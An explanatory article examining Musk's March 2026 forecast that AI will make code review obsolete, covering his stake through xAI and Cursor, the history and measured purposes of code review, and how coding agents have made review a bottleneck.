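# Musk's March 2026 forecast that AI will end code review

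## What did Musk say, and what stake does he have in it?

In code review, someone or something other than the author of a change to a computer program checks it, usually before it becomes part of the program. In most professional teams, the reviewer has been another programmer. In March 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on his social network X that code review would "swiftly become a thing of the past". He was replying to Logan Kilpatrick, who works on AI at Google and had remarked on how fast review had become the bottleneck in making software. News sites reported Musk's reply as a forecast about jobs.

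### From pull request to merge

Suppose a web shop promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more. A customer whose order comes to exactly $50 has to pay for shipping, and complains. A developer traces the fault to one line of code, which checks whether the total is greater than 50, and replaces it:

```
- if order_total > 50:
+ if order_total >= 50:
```

Those two lines are a diff, which lists what a change removes (marked with a minus), adds (marked with a plus) or alters. Before the new line goes into the shop's program, the developer submits it as a pull request, which *The last reader* (Ward, 2026) defines as a proposed code change waiting for a reviewer's sign-off. Automated tests run on it and pass.

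A colleague then opens the pull request and reads the diff. He remembers that the shopping cart page has its own copy of the rule, so a customer with a $50 order would get free shipping and still see a message urging them to spend more. No test caught this because nobody had written one for it. (Engineers in *The executive's guide*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, regard tests as necessary but not sufficient for a similar reason.) He asks her to correct the problem and approves the change once she has. His approval is the sign-off, the recorded permission for which he is answerable. She can now merge the change, adding it to the code that the whole team shares.

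In this story, AI could write the fix or review it. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little human direction. It could start from the customer's complaint, find the faulty line, fix it and open the pull request. An AI reviewer examines a pull request and reports problems in it, and it might flag the cart page before the colleague has looked. Human review means a person reads the change before the merge. Someone who approves the change without reading it has given a sign-off but hasn't done human review.

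### The exchange on X

The CSR Journal's *Elon Musk Foresees AI Taking Over Code Review Jobs from Software Engineers* gives the fullest account of the two posts. Kilpatrick wrote that the bottleneck had moved from code generation to code review so quickly "that it is actually a bit jarring". Musk replied, "Even code review will swiftly become a thing of the past."

That is the whole reported forecast. Musk named no company, jobs or date in it, and gave no reasons. The magazine didn't say when he wrote the posts. Its article includes a remark by an engineer that was in the press by 6 March, so the article can't be older than that remark.

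The coverage added a good deal to what was said. The magazine's headline mentions "jobs", while the article describes code review as a task that AI could soon take over. "Job" can also mean a task, so the headline isn't flatly wrong, but many readers will have taken it to be about employment. NewsBytes, another news site, changed Kilpatrick's half of the exchange, reporting that he said AI was getting good at checking code. In the quoted exchange, he instead said that review had become the constraint, which happens when code is written faster than it can be checked.

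The magazine had no reasons from Musk to report, so it supplied some of its own by describing a new system from Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the startup Anysphere. The system starts AI agents automatically, for example when new code arrives, and alerts an engineer only when one is needed. The magazine quoted Jonas Nelle, who leads Cursor's engineering for such agents, as saying, "It's not that humans are completely out of the picture." Nelle was talking to the news site TechCrunch about the product (IntelliBrain, 2026), though the quote reads like a comment on Musk's post when placed next to it. Dataconomy carried the same remark in its report of the launch. The quote is also odd support for Musk, since Nelle went on to describe people being "called in at the right points in this conveyor belt".

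### Three claims in one sentence

Taken literally, Musk's sentence is more radical than the headlines. A check by an AI reviewer is still code review, so if code review is ending, no person or AI will examine the change to the shipping rule before the merge. The CSR Journal took the milder reading, that AI will do the reviewing, and most readers would probably do the same. Even then, a reader could take three claims from the sentence: that AI can review code, that humans will stop reviewing it, and that jobs will disappear. Evidence for one of these claims can give almost no support to another.

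Whether AI can review code is a question of ability, and it is the easiest question to test. Researchers can give an AI reviewer a set of changes with known bugs, count how many it finds and how many of its reports are false, and compare the results with those of a competent person reviewing the same changes. A good reviewer would reliably report the forgotten cart page without burying it under twenty complaints about variable names.

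Bug counts may be too low a standard, though. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, a series of notes on software development, relayed David Poll's argument that people overrate review as a way to catch bugs. For Poll, review answers the question "Should this be part of my product?" An AI reviewer could find every mistake in the free-shipping rule without helping to decide whether the shop should have such a rule.

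The claim that humans will stop reviewing code is about what people do. Companies merging changes that no person has read would support it, especially if they do so with code where mistakes do serious damage and continue after something has broken. The claim would be weaker if companies tried this and went back to human review, or if a law or contract required a human reader. AI's ability to review code isn't enough to make the claim true, and it isn't strictly necessary either. A team with far too many pull requests may stop reading them because it lacks the time, even if AI can't review them well.

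People could also stop reading the code but remain responsible for it. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdrew his advice from two years earlier to review every line of AI-generated code. He still wants some review of every change, by an AI agent where that is good enough, and a person who "owns the decision" to ship it. If practice follows Osmani, much human review in the strict sense will disappear, but a person will still sign off on every change.

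As for jobs, Ward's essay shows how little they need to move with the other two claims. He imagines a senior engineer on a Friday afternoon with one last pull request to review. From Monday, no human at the company will read the code. The engineer can't follow the change, though all the tests pass, and hesitates between approving it and demanding something more readable. This is human review ending completely, and yet the engineer keeps the same job, title and pay. (The daily work is another matter. Ward's engineer feels that a craft built over twenty years has gone.)

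Coding agents could also put many programmers out of work while the remaining ones spend all day reviewing what the agents produce. A fall in programmers' employment is therefore weak evidence about code review by itself. It would be more informative to compare firms that have handed review to AI with similar firms that haven't. The jobs claim would gain support if the first group cut developers and the second didn't, and lose some if their headcounts moved together.

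### Musk's stake

Musk had a commercial interest in the subject when he posted, and a much bigger one five months later. SpaceX had absorbed his AI company xAI, maker of the Grok models, in February 2026. A company that sells AI for writing code has a reason to want customers to believe that the queue for review is temporary, because having to read everything the AI produces limits how much of it they can use.

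xAI was in poor shape that month. On 12 March Musk posted that it was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, as related in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Four days later only two of the company's founders besides Musk were left, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*.

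Coding was a particular weakness. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026), published in April, cites unnamed insiders who said that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools did it better, and that some xAI staff were writing code with Claude, the model of its competitor Anthropic. These accounts indicate that Musk's own AI had not already made reviewers unnecessary when he posted his forecast in March.

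Musk turned to Cursor for a remedy, in stages. In mid-March xAI hired two of Cursor's senior product engineers, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg. Both confirmed the move on X, according to Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (2026). Woo and Wayt, in *XAI Hires Two Senior Leaders From Cursor to Catch Up on Coding*, described the hires as part of an effort to close the gap with rivals.

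In April SpaceX disclosed that it had an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The investor Tunguz put the price of the option at $10 billion. On 16 June, days after SpaceX went public, it announced a binding agreement at the $60 billion value. Citing the company's filing, Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* that SpaceX would pay entirely in its own shares and Cursor would remain as a wholly owned subsidiary. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX Has Officially Acquired AI Coding Startup Cursor* that the purchase was final by 15 August.

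The purchase gave Musk a direct interest in code review as well as code writing. Cursor already had an AI reviewer, Bugbot, and in December 2025 it had bought Graphite, a code review company, for more than $290 million. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said it bought Graphite because review was taking up a growing share of developers' time, according to LogRocket. Journalists had cited Cursor in March to make Musk's forecast plausible. By August he owned the company, which was selling a replacement for the code review he had said would disappear.

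Musk's stake is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. He also didn't promote AI coding at every opportunity. On 11 March, Fortune reported that Musk had responded "Proceed with caution" to news that Amazon had called a mandatory meeting about recent outages, at least one of them connected with AI-assisted coding (Rogelberg, 2026). He could consistently think that AI-written code needs care now and won't need human reviewers later, but the warning suggests he thought AI coding was still some way from that point.

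### His other forecasts

Musk's reply to Kilpatrick was a mild version of what he had been saying all year. On a podcast in January, he argued that AI would replace white-collar work first because it can do anything that consists of changing bits of information. He added that AI could already replace most jobs, as quoted in Outlook Business' *Are Silicon Valley Techbros Overhyping the AI Job Threat?*. Later he told Guillermo Rauch, head of the software company Vercel, that AI would outdo people at every purely digital task, including coding, by the end of 2027, The Free Press Journal reported. Headlines that put "jobs" into the March story added a claim that Musk does appear to believe but had not made in that reply.

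His forecast about coding is the most useful for comparison because it came with a date. Programmers write source code, which is human-readable text, and a program called a compiler translates it into binary, the instructions that a processor runs. Musk predicted that AI would skip the source code and create "the binary directly", so that people would no longer "even bother doing coding". He said this would happen "maybe even by the end of this year", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk* (2026), though many headlines dropped the "maybe".

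The remark reached a wide audience in June, when NDTV and others covered it as news, but Musk had made it earlier. 24/7 Wall St. placed it at a recent conference. Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026) and engrlog's *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* both traced it to an xAI all-staff meeting. engrlog was responding to a Reuters report of that meeting, months before the June headlines.

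If AI wrote binaries directly, as Musk forecast, human review would stop, because the colleague who spotted the cart page could not make sense of a diff of machine instructions. Machine Design's *Will AI Replace Programmers?* quoted an engineer, Woon, who agreed that programming languages may become obsolete but doubted that it would happen in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, Woon looks right about the date. AI does write a great deal of software, but it writes it in programming languages. By June, Anthropic was reporting that AI generated most of the code merged into its systems. A patient person could work through even the baffling pull request in Ward's November essay, with its strange names and dense logic.

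In April 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, but that deadline passed without such a system. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, compared that prediction with his overoptimistic dates for self-driving cars, a Mars mission promised for 2024, and Tesla's Cybertruck, which arrived two years late.

Musk has also met deadlines that sounded like bluster. In 2017 he offered to install a 100-megawatt battery in South Australia within 100 days of signing the contract, or charge nothing, and Tesla finished in time. But that promise was about his own company's work, while the end of code review depends on the decisions of thousands of other companies and on their customers and regulators. His record is a reason to doubt his timing more than the direction of change he predicts, and the only timing he gave in the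 March post was "swiftly".

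## What is code review for, and who does it?

Code review, which Musk expects to disappear, began as a meeting. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM published rules for "inspections", in which a small group checked a colleague's program together for mistakes. Programmers today mostly review each other's changes alone and in writing, and they want reviews to do more than find bugs.

### From inspections to pull requests

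Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, divided an inspection into five steps. The designer first explains the program to the group, and everyone then studies the documents alone. At the meeting, one member talks the others through the logic, covering every branch at least once, and they interrupt when they see an error. They write it down and move on, because Fagan didn't want the group to start redesigning the program. The author makes the corrections afterwards, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, checks that nothing has been left out. (Later accounts, including Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, put a planning step in front.)

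One inspection of systems software took four people a combined 90 to 100 hours, or about three working days each. Fagan argued that this time was well spent, since correcting an error early cost 10 to 100 times less than correcting it late. In his IBM study, inspections raised coding productivity by 23%, and the inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code that had received only a "walk-through", a looser kind of group reading. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of one program's design and code found 82% of the errors discovered through its first six months of use, and testing found the rest.

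That 82% is a high recall, which is the share of known bugs that reviewers find. But Fagan was assessing his own method on a few projects, and he warned that the IBM results were not representative of every situation. The known bugs also exclude any error that nobody had noticed after six months.

The programmer Kent Beck recalls in *Party of One for Code Review!* that hardly anyone did inspections, because they were too much work. Programmers kept Fagan's central idea, that other people notice problems the author can't see, and dropped the formal roles and checklists. Open-source projects then gave them a new reason to review, because these projects accept code from outsiders. Project members often didn't know who had written a change or whether to trust it, and couldn't count on the author working at the same time as they did.

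Code review therefore moved into writing. According to Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues in *Modern Code Review* (2018), most large open-source projects circulated proposed changes through mailing lists and similar channels until the late 2000s. Review tools then made this more orderly by showing reviewers a diff and letting them comment on particular lines. GitHub's pull requests work much the same way.

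Reviews became small and quick. Sadowski and colleagues analysed the records of about 9 million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer. The median review took less than four hours from start to finish, which is too short for a Fagan inspection. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections.

### Five purposes

Much of the evidence on why people review code comes from Microsoft. For their 2013 study, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 employees review code and interviewed them, then surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

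Finding bugs was the top reason, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. The forgotten cart page in the free-shipping example is a fairly typical catch, since the author's change worked but she had missed a case.

Keeping code maintainable was close behind, at 39%. A reviewer might ask the author to delete an unused function or rename a variable called `x2`. These changes don't affect how the program behaves, but they make the next person to work on it less likely to misread it. Maintainability was the original purpose of code review at Google. One of the company's first employees told Sadowski that the main aim was to force developers to write code that others could understand, and that catching bugs was welcome but secondary.

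Review also spreads knowledge in both directions between the programmer and the reviewer. A new employee who reviews the shipping fix learns that the rule exists in two places, while one who wrote the fix would learn the same from the reviewer's comment. This fits Google's records, in which developers who had joined within the past year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Only 8% of the Microsoft programmers ranked knowledge transfer first, but all but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought it up without being asked.

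Code review also keeps people aware of what everyone else is changing. One Microsoft developer added his whole team's mailing list to a review so they would all know about the change before he made it. A tester reviewing a colleague's new feature realised that he could use it elsewhere. Managers also liked the transparency, because they didn't want anyone changing the code in secret.

The last purpose is accountability. If the shipping fix gives free delivery to every customer by mistake, the shop can look up who approved it and ask why. Whether a change needs approval depends on the company. Google required approval from an owner of the code, while Microsoft's review tool recorded sign-offs but let developers merge without one.

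Accountability was not among the leading motives in the Microsoft survey, but AI has made developers think about it more. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2025), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank. Several expected people would still have to review AI-generated code so that someone was responsible for it, and one mentioned avoiding lawsuits. An AI reviewer could plausibly help with the other four purposes, but it can't be held accountable the way an employee can.

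### What reviewers actually deliver

Bacchelli and Bird also checked whether reviewers' comments matched their stated aims. They sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions across Microsoft by hand. Only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to the code. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a missed corner case. Five of the 570 comments were about security.

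The explanation they favoured was that reviewers often don't understand the change well enough. Anyone can see from a diff that a variable has a bad name, but to catch the problem with the cart page, a reviewer has to know about code that isn't in the diff. The surveyed programmers said that finding defects took more understanding than any other purpose of review, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Some of those interviewed complained that reviewers focused on formatting because it was easy.

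Two years later, a second Microsoft team made the same point in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015). They reported that about 15% of review comments indicated a possible defect, while at least half concerned maintainability. They too found that reviewers gave more useful comments on code they had seen before. Code authors judged 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third time seeing it.

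Czerwonka and colleagues overstate their evidence in their title. In the text, a two-page summary of a talk, they make the narrower claim that reviews often don't find faults serious enough to block a change. Monperrus cites the summary to show that human reviewers miss deep bugs in a program's logic, but Czerwonka and colleagues didn't sort bugs into deep and shallow ones. Bacchelli and Bird are the better source for that claim because they examined what kinds of defects reviewers raised and found few deep or subtle ones.

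The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out a more basic problem with both percentages. They measure the share of comments that concern defects, not the detection rate, which is the share of defects that reviewers find. Suppose the colleague at the web shop had written one comment about the bug on the cart page and six about variable names. Only 14% of his comments would have concerned a defect, as in the Microsoft sample, yet he would have found the only bug. Calculating the detection rate requires knowing how many bugs the changes contained, which neither Microsoft team reported.

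Entropic Thoughts cites more favourable numbers from two books. The first, from 2003, says review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time. The second, from 2010, gives a rate of roughly one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of reviewing in a day, but only for people who read fewer than about 50 lines per ten minutes. These figures are second-hand, and both books are older than the Microsoft studies, but the figures are at least about how many bugs reviewers find.

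Google's developers seem to have valued code review without expecting it to catch much. Sadowski and colleagues asked engineers about a change that had recently been through review. All 44 who replied considered code review at Google valuable, but only two said that the comments on their change had found a bug. Two answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but if the same proportion held across the roughly 20,000 changes Google's developers were making every working day, reviewers would have been catching some 900 bugs a day.

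An AI reviewer therefore has to do better than human reviewers, whose performance none of these studies measured properly. Human reviewers may perform poorly when they are in a hurry and don't know the code.

### About three hours a week

In the Google study, Sadowski and colleagues tracked what developers did in the review tool and related software over five weeks from October 2016. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review and a median of 2.6, or 8% and 6.5% of a 40-hour week. Monperrus, who argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human review, cites the study when he writes that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, but the study doesn't contain that figure.

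The measurement may be a little low. It treated a review session as over after ten minutes without activity, so it would have stopped counting the time of a reviewer who spent 15 minutes reading a difficult diff. If the tracking missed a fifth of all review time, the true average would be 10%. The lower end of Monperrus's range is therefore not absurd, but this source doesn't support it.

The upper end matches the average that Czerwonka and colleagues gave, six hours a week, which is 15% of a 40-hour week. They took that figure from a 2013 survey by Amiangshu Bosu and Jeffrey Carver, not from Microsoft's own records. Sadowski and colleagues contrasted their result with 6.4 hours a week in open-source projects, where developers had estimated their own time.

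Newer surveys are closer to Google's figure, though they also rely on people's own estimates. In the survey by Dorner and colleagues, which ran from December 2024 to November 2025, the median was about three hours a week. The middle half of respondents reported between two and six hours, and a few reported up to 16. Among people who write software for scientific research, 84% spent no more than five hours a week on review, according to *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025).

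Three hours a week is a reasonable estimate of the time a typical developer spent on review before coding agents became as capable as they are now, and a heavy reviewer spent 10 to 15% of the working week. At Google's average, a company with 1,000 developers would spend the equivalent of 80 full-time jobs on reading each other's changes, or less than half a day a week per developer. These hours leave out the time developers spend waiting for reviews of their own changes and responding to them. Of the developers Dorner and colleagues surveyed, 47% expected to spend more time on review in five years, and 23% expected to spend less.

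### A task more than an occupation

People with other jobs do nearly all of this reviewing. In a book about its engineering practices, Google says every engineer is responsible for both sending out changes and reviewing other people's. The median developer there wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four.

Some people review code but rarely write it. *Review frequency*, an analysis by Graphite, the code review company that Cursor now owns, found that 24% of active reviewers merged no pull requests of their own in a typical week. They reviewed less often than colleagues who also wrote code, which suggests that they aren't professional code reviewers. Many are presumably managers or senior engineers with plenty of other work.

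A few jobs consist mainly of checking code, though not all of that checking is code review. Software testers mostly run a program and try to make it fail, without necessarily reading the code. But the jobs overlap, and seven of the 17 people whom Bacchelli and Bird watched reviewing code were testers. Security auditors look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, often examining a whole program long after its changes were merged. Some companies also have specialists who examine changes for security before the merge.

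Maintainers of popular open-source projects are probably the closest to full-time code reviewers, since they may spend much of their time judging changes sent in by strangers. Many are volunteers. In a newer kind of paid work, AI companies hire programmers, often as freelancers, to grade code written by their models, and the grades help to train or test those models. Usually no team is waiting to merge the code, so this is not code review in the ordinary sense, even if it takes the same skills.

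Official statistics have no category for code reviewers. The United States' Standard Occupational Classification has separate entries for software developers, for computer programmers, and for software quality assurance analysts and testers. Developers are counted as developers no matter how much of their week they spend reviewing code. Many security auditors would fall under information security analysts, a group that also includes people who protect networks and read little code. The international classification, ISCO-08, puts testers in a residual group of software developers and analysts "not elsewhere classified".

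Employment figures would normally count a salaried maintainer as a software developer and leave out volunteers. Freelance graders are also hard to find in these figures, because the main US survey of employment by occupation excludes the self-employed. No category in these statistics covers only code reviewers, so none would drop to zero if every company gave up human review.

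## Why has reviewing code become the bottleneck?

When people wrote the code, about three hours of reviewing a week was enough, because a change usually took longer to write than to read. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the open-source developer Armin Ronacher (2026) recalls that teams whose members both wrote and reviewed code never felt they should program more slowly. Coding agents can now write a change in minutes, but people don't read any faster.

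### How a backlog grows

Suppose a team of eight developers submits 40 pull requests a week, and each takes 30 minutes to review. The team needs 20 hours a week for reviewing. Each developer has slightly more than three hours for it, or about 25 hours in total, so the team keeps up.

The team then adopts coding agents, and its output quadruples to 160 pull requests a week. Reviewing them all would take 80 hours. In their 25 hours, the developers can review only 50, so the backlog grows by 110 every week.

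| After | Pull requests waiting | Hours needed to review them | Weeks of work at 25 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 110 | 55 | 2.2 |
| 4 weeks | 440 | 220 | 8.8 |
| 12 weeks | 1,320 | 660 | 26.4 |

If changes are reviewed in order, a developer who submits one after 12 weeks will wait about six months for a review. An increase smaller than fourfold can eventually cause the same delay. Reviewing fifty pull requests takes all 25 hours available each week, so the queue will keep growing if output rises by more than a quarter and stays there.

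Delays in review also create work. Ronacher points out that many pull requests in a long queue become impossible to merge because the surrounding code has changed, and by then their creators may have lost interest. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a week when a delay made extra work for a team in Google's Office of the CTO. Boonstra's new feature was too big for any one reviewer to grasp, and the smaller pull requests split from it depended on one another. Colleagues approved some of them while one waited for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week, the team's shared code no longer worked.

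The team of eight could keep up by cutting its time on each pull request from 30 minutes to about nine. It could also spend more hours reviewing, since developers who no longer type the code have time to spare, and 80 hours a week is only ten per developer. But at 16 times the original output, reviewing would take all 320 hours that eight people work in a week, so adding hours only delays the problem if output keeps growing.

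### How much code AI writes

The broadest count is in GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Those agent-drafted pull requests numbered 110 million, about six times as many as in March. If both figures are right, the total from people and agents combined more than doubled in six months. GitHub sells AI tools for writing and reviewing code, and it published the count while launching another, Copilot Fusion, according to Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026).

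Anthropic, which also sells both kinds of tool, has published the most detail about its own code. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts Claude's share of the code the company merged in May at more than 80%, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and is more careful than the 90% or more that its executives have cited, which includes scripts and experiments. An earlier outside check by the AI safety group Redwood Research, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, concluded that a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was probably false in a straightforward sense, although he had said it was true.

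Output per engineer matters more for the review queue than Claude's share. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The rise in pull requests is much smaller. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* puts it at 67% per engineer per day as staff adopted Claude Code. Even a 67% increase would be more than enough to overwhelm the team of eight.

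Growth then sped up. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure looks more like a peak than a monthly average. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on the 9th.

Most companies are far from this. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, from the developer productivity research firm DX, reports on a survey of developers at more than 500 organisations in early 2026. On average, they said AI had written about 30% of their merged code. The developers were guessing, while Anthropic traced lines of code, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in method is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

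### Are changes waiting longer?

The clearest evidence of delay comes from Faros AI, which sells products in this market. It tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, and *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) relays the results from March 2026. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median review time rose more than fivefold, while the average review time and the wait for a first review both roughly doubled. Teams with disciplined engineering practices fared no better than the rest. Merges without any review rose by 31.3%, which could mean, for example, a rise from 10% of merges to 13%.

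Osmani also cites a finding by GitClear, a code analysis company, that daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users but only about 12% more than they themselves did a year earlier. He takes this to mean four times the code to review for a tenth more value. But only the 12% figure compares the same people over time. The fourfold figure compares daily users with non-users, and much of that gap may exist because prolific programmers use more AI.

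Demand for help with reviewing has grown. GitHub said in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, from March 2026, that use of its AI reviewer had grown tenfold in under a year, to more than one in five code reviews on the site. More than 12,000 organisations were running it on every pull request. GitHub sells the tool, and its figures don't show whether people read less code as a result, since a person may review the same change.

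In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, university researchers Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience. Of these, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% said the increase was moderate or significant.

Independent data on merge times seem to contradict the claim that review is a bottleneck, but they cover only merged changes and so leave out everything still in the queue. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed public GitHub projects and found that agents' pull requests were merged several times faster than people's. Some of that speed may come from developers checking their own agents' work. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding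 figure for human-written ones was 21.5%.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people had begun reviewing a larger share of agents' code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written code. Another 2026 study, by Yu and colleagues, found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents. Both findings could be right if more changes get a human review but each review is less thorough.

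Researchers disagree about whether agents' pull requests are larger or smaller than people's. Most find that projects accept agents' pull requests less often, but one study found higher acceptance for those by Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Many of these studies use the same dataset but include different agents and projects. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests got either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether they counted the developer who started the agent as a reviewer or as the author.

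### From more code to shallower reviews

Because of this ambiguity, Agarwal and colleagues studied what developers were writing about review, hoping to find the causes behind the numbers. They collected 31,079 Reddit threads and 7,630 web articles. To keep the articles balanced, they paired each search for how AI was changing review with one for why it hadn't. They used a language model to remove documents that weren't about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026.

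They then had three AI "coders" label the claims in the sample and attach a verbatim quote to every label. One coder was neutral, one looked for ways AI might erode review, and one looked for ways AI might strengthen it. The researchers used the labels, about 4,800 in all, to build a theory largely by hand. The theory has 26 factors and 67 links between them.

The "3100" in the title is the number of documents, and a single Reddit thread can hold many people's opinions. Companies selling AI tools wrote some of the material, and AI may have written some too. Agarwal and colleagues rightly present their links as hypotheses for others to test.

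More code means more to review, so reviewers give each change less attention and miss more. In nine minutes, the colleague at the web shop could read the two lines of the free-shipping fix, but he might not think of the cart page. The load also tires reviewers, which leads them to skim. Spending more of the week on review would shorten the queue, but many developers find reviewing draining. One wrote that a few hours of reading AI-generated code was more tiring than writing code for twice as long.

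Each line of AI-written code is also harder to review. The code tends to look clean and professional, which makes reviewers less wary. Sceptical reviewers read more closely and catch more, but they take longer, which lengthens the queue. There may also be nobody who knows why the code was written the way it was, so the reviewer has to work out what it was meant to do before judging whether it does it. Osmani is optimistic about this last problem because agents often reason at length about what they are doing, and tools could attach that reasoning to the pull request instead of discarding it.

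The most worrying part of the theory is a feedback loop. Reviewers learn a program by reading changes carefully and writing code themselves. If they skim the changes and leave the writing to agents, they understand the program less well, and their next review is worse. The team's merge figures could stay excellent for months while this happens.

Developers disagree about how to fix the bottleneck. Handing the whole review to AI would clear the queue, but the documents contain conflicting claims about how that affects quality and security. Agarwal and colleagues expect less waiting if a team requires human sign-off only for risky changes, and more if it requires sign-off for everything. They say AI could improve one team's reviews and ruin another's, depending on how skilled the reviewers are and how the team organises review.

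### How reviewers ration their time

Rahman and colleagues asked their respondents how they decide what to review first when there is too much to read. The respondents came from 31 countries, and most had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

Only 19.2% of respondents said they applied the same criteria for starting a review whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Before reviewing an AI-written change, two-thirds wanted it to pass its automated tests, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-generated description, which 64.9% selected. About half selected very large changes that nobody had broken up, and about half selected missing tests.

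Passing tests wasn't always enough for people to accept a change. Rahman and colleagues asked how likely people were to accept various changes by humans and by AI without further explanation if all the tests passed. The gap was widest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does: 52.3% were likely to accept a human's refactoring, against 19.7% for an AI's. For security-sensitive code the figures were 8.4% and 5.4%, so reviewers wanted an explanation whoever wrote it. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation.

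Much of the resentment in the survey was about who does the work. One respondent objected to changes that save the author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour. Some reviewers had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output because they doubted anyone would learn from them. Without those comments, review no longer serves one of its older purposes, teaching, even when it still catches the bugs.

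Open-source maintainers are especially exposed, because strangers can send them as many changes as they like. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found policies on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

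Respondents suggested tougher limits, such as capping how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open or refusing any that the project hasn't asked for. Such defences can shut out beginners as well as spam. Afroz and colleagues, also cited in the survey paper, studied 294 projects and found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than they estimated it would otherwise have been.

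Some maintainers use AI to handle the large number of pull requests. Osmani has agents sort them by risk, but he still decides what to merge. He spends a few minutes confirming the ones the agents rate as safe and reads the dangerous ones carefully.

### Slowing down or giving in

When Ronacher wrote his essay in February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had more than 2,500 open pull requests. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take one person more than seven months of full-time work.

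A project can limit how much code comes in for review. Pi, an open-source coding agent, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust, and it takes breaks from open-source work that Ronacher calls "OSS vacations". A company could similarly limit how much code its agents produce. Such limits keep reviewing manageable, but they give up some of the speed that made agents attractive, which is hard to do if competitors don't.

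The alternative is to give in and let machines turn customers' complaints into changes and review one another's work, while people "rubber stamp in the morning". Ronacher compares this to the mechanisation of weaving, after which the factory, rather than the individual weaver, was responsible for bad cloth. He finds the prospect unappealing and doesn't see how software would get there. As long as he is accountable for what he ships, he has to understand it, so he remains the bottleneck however fast the machines become.

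Ronacher's textile history also helps explain why Kilpatrick's remark about the bottleneck can support Musk. Faster weaving made yarn scarce, which gave people a reason to speed up spinning. If software follows the same pattern, the queue for review is a reason to expect that someone will automate reviewing. Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits this pattern. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, a member of the team behind its coding agent said code review was one of the things now slowing the team down, and in June the company called human review "a new bottleneck". By October, Anthropic was instead blaming the systems that store, build and test its code. At 30 minutes each, 30,000 changes would take 15,000 hours to review, a full day's work for nearly 1,900 people. Either reviews at Anthropic have become much quicker or people no longer read most of the changes.

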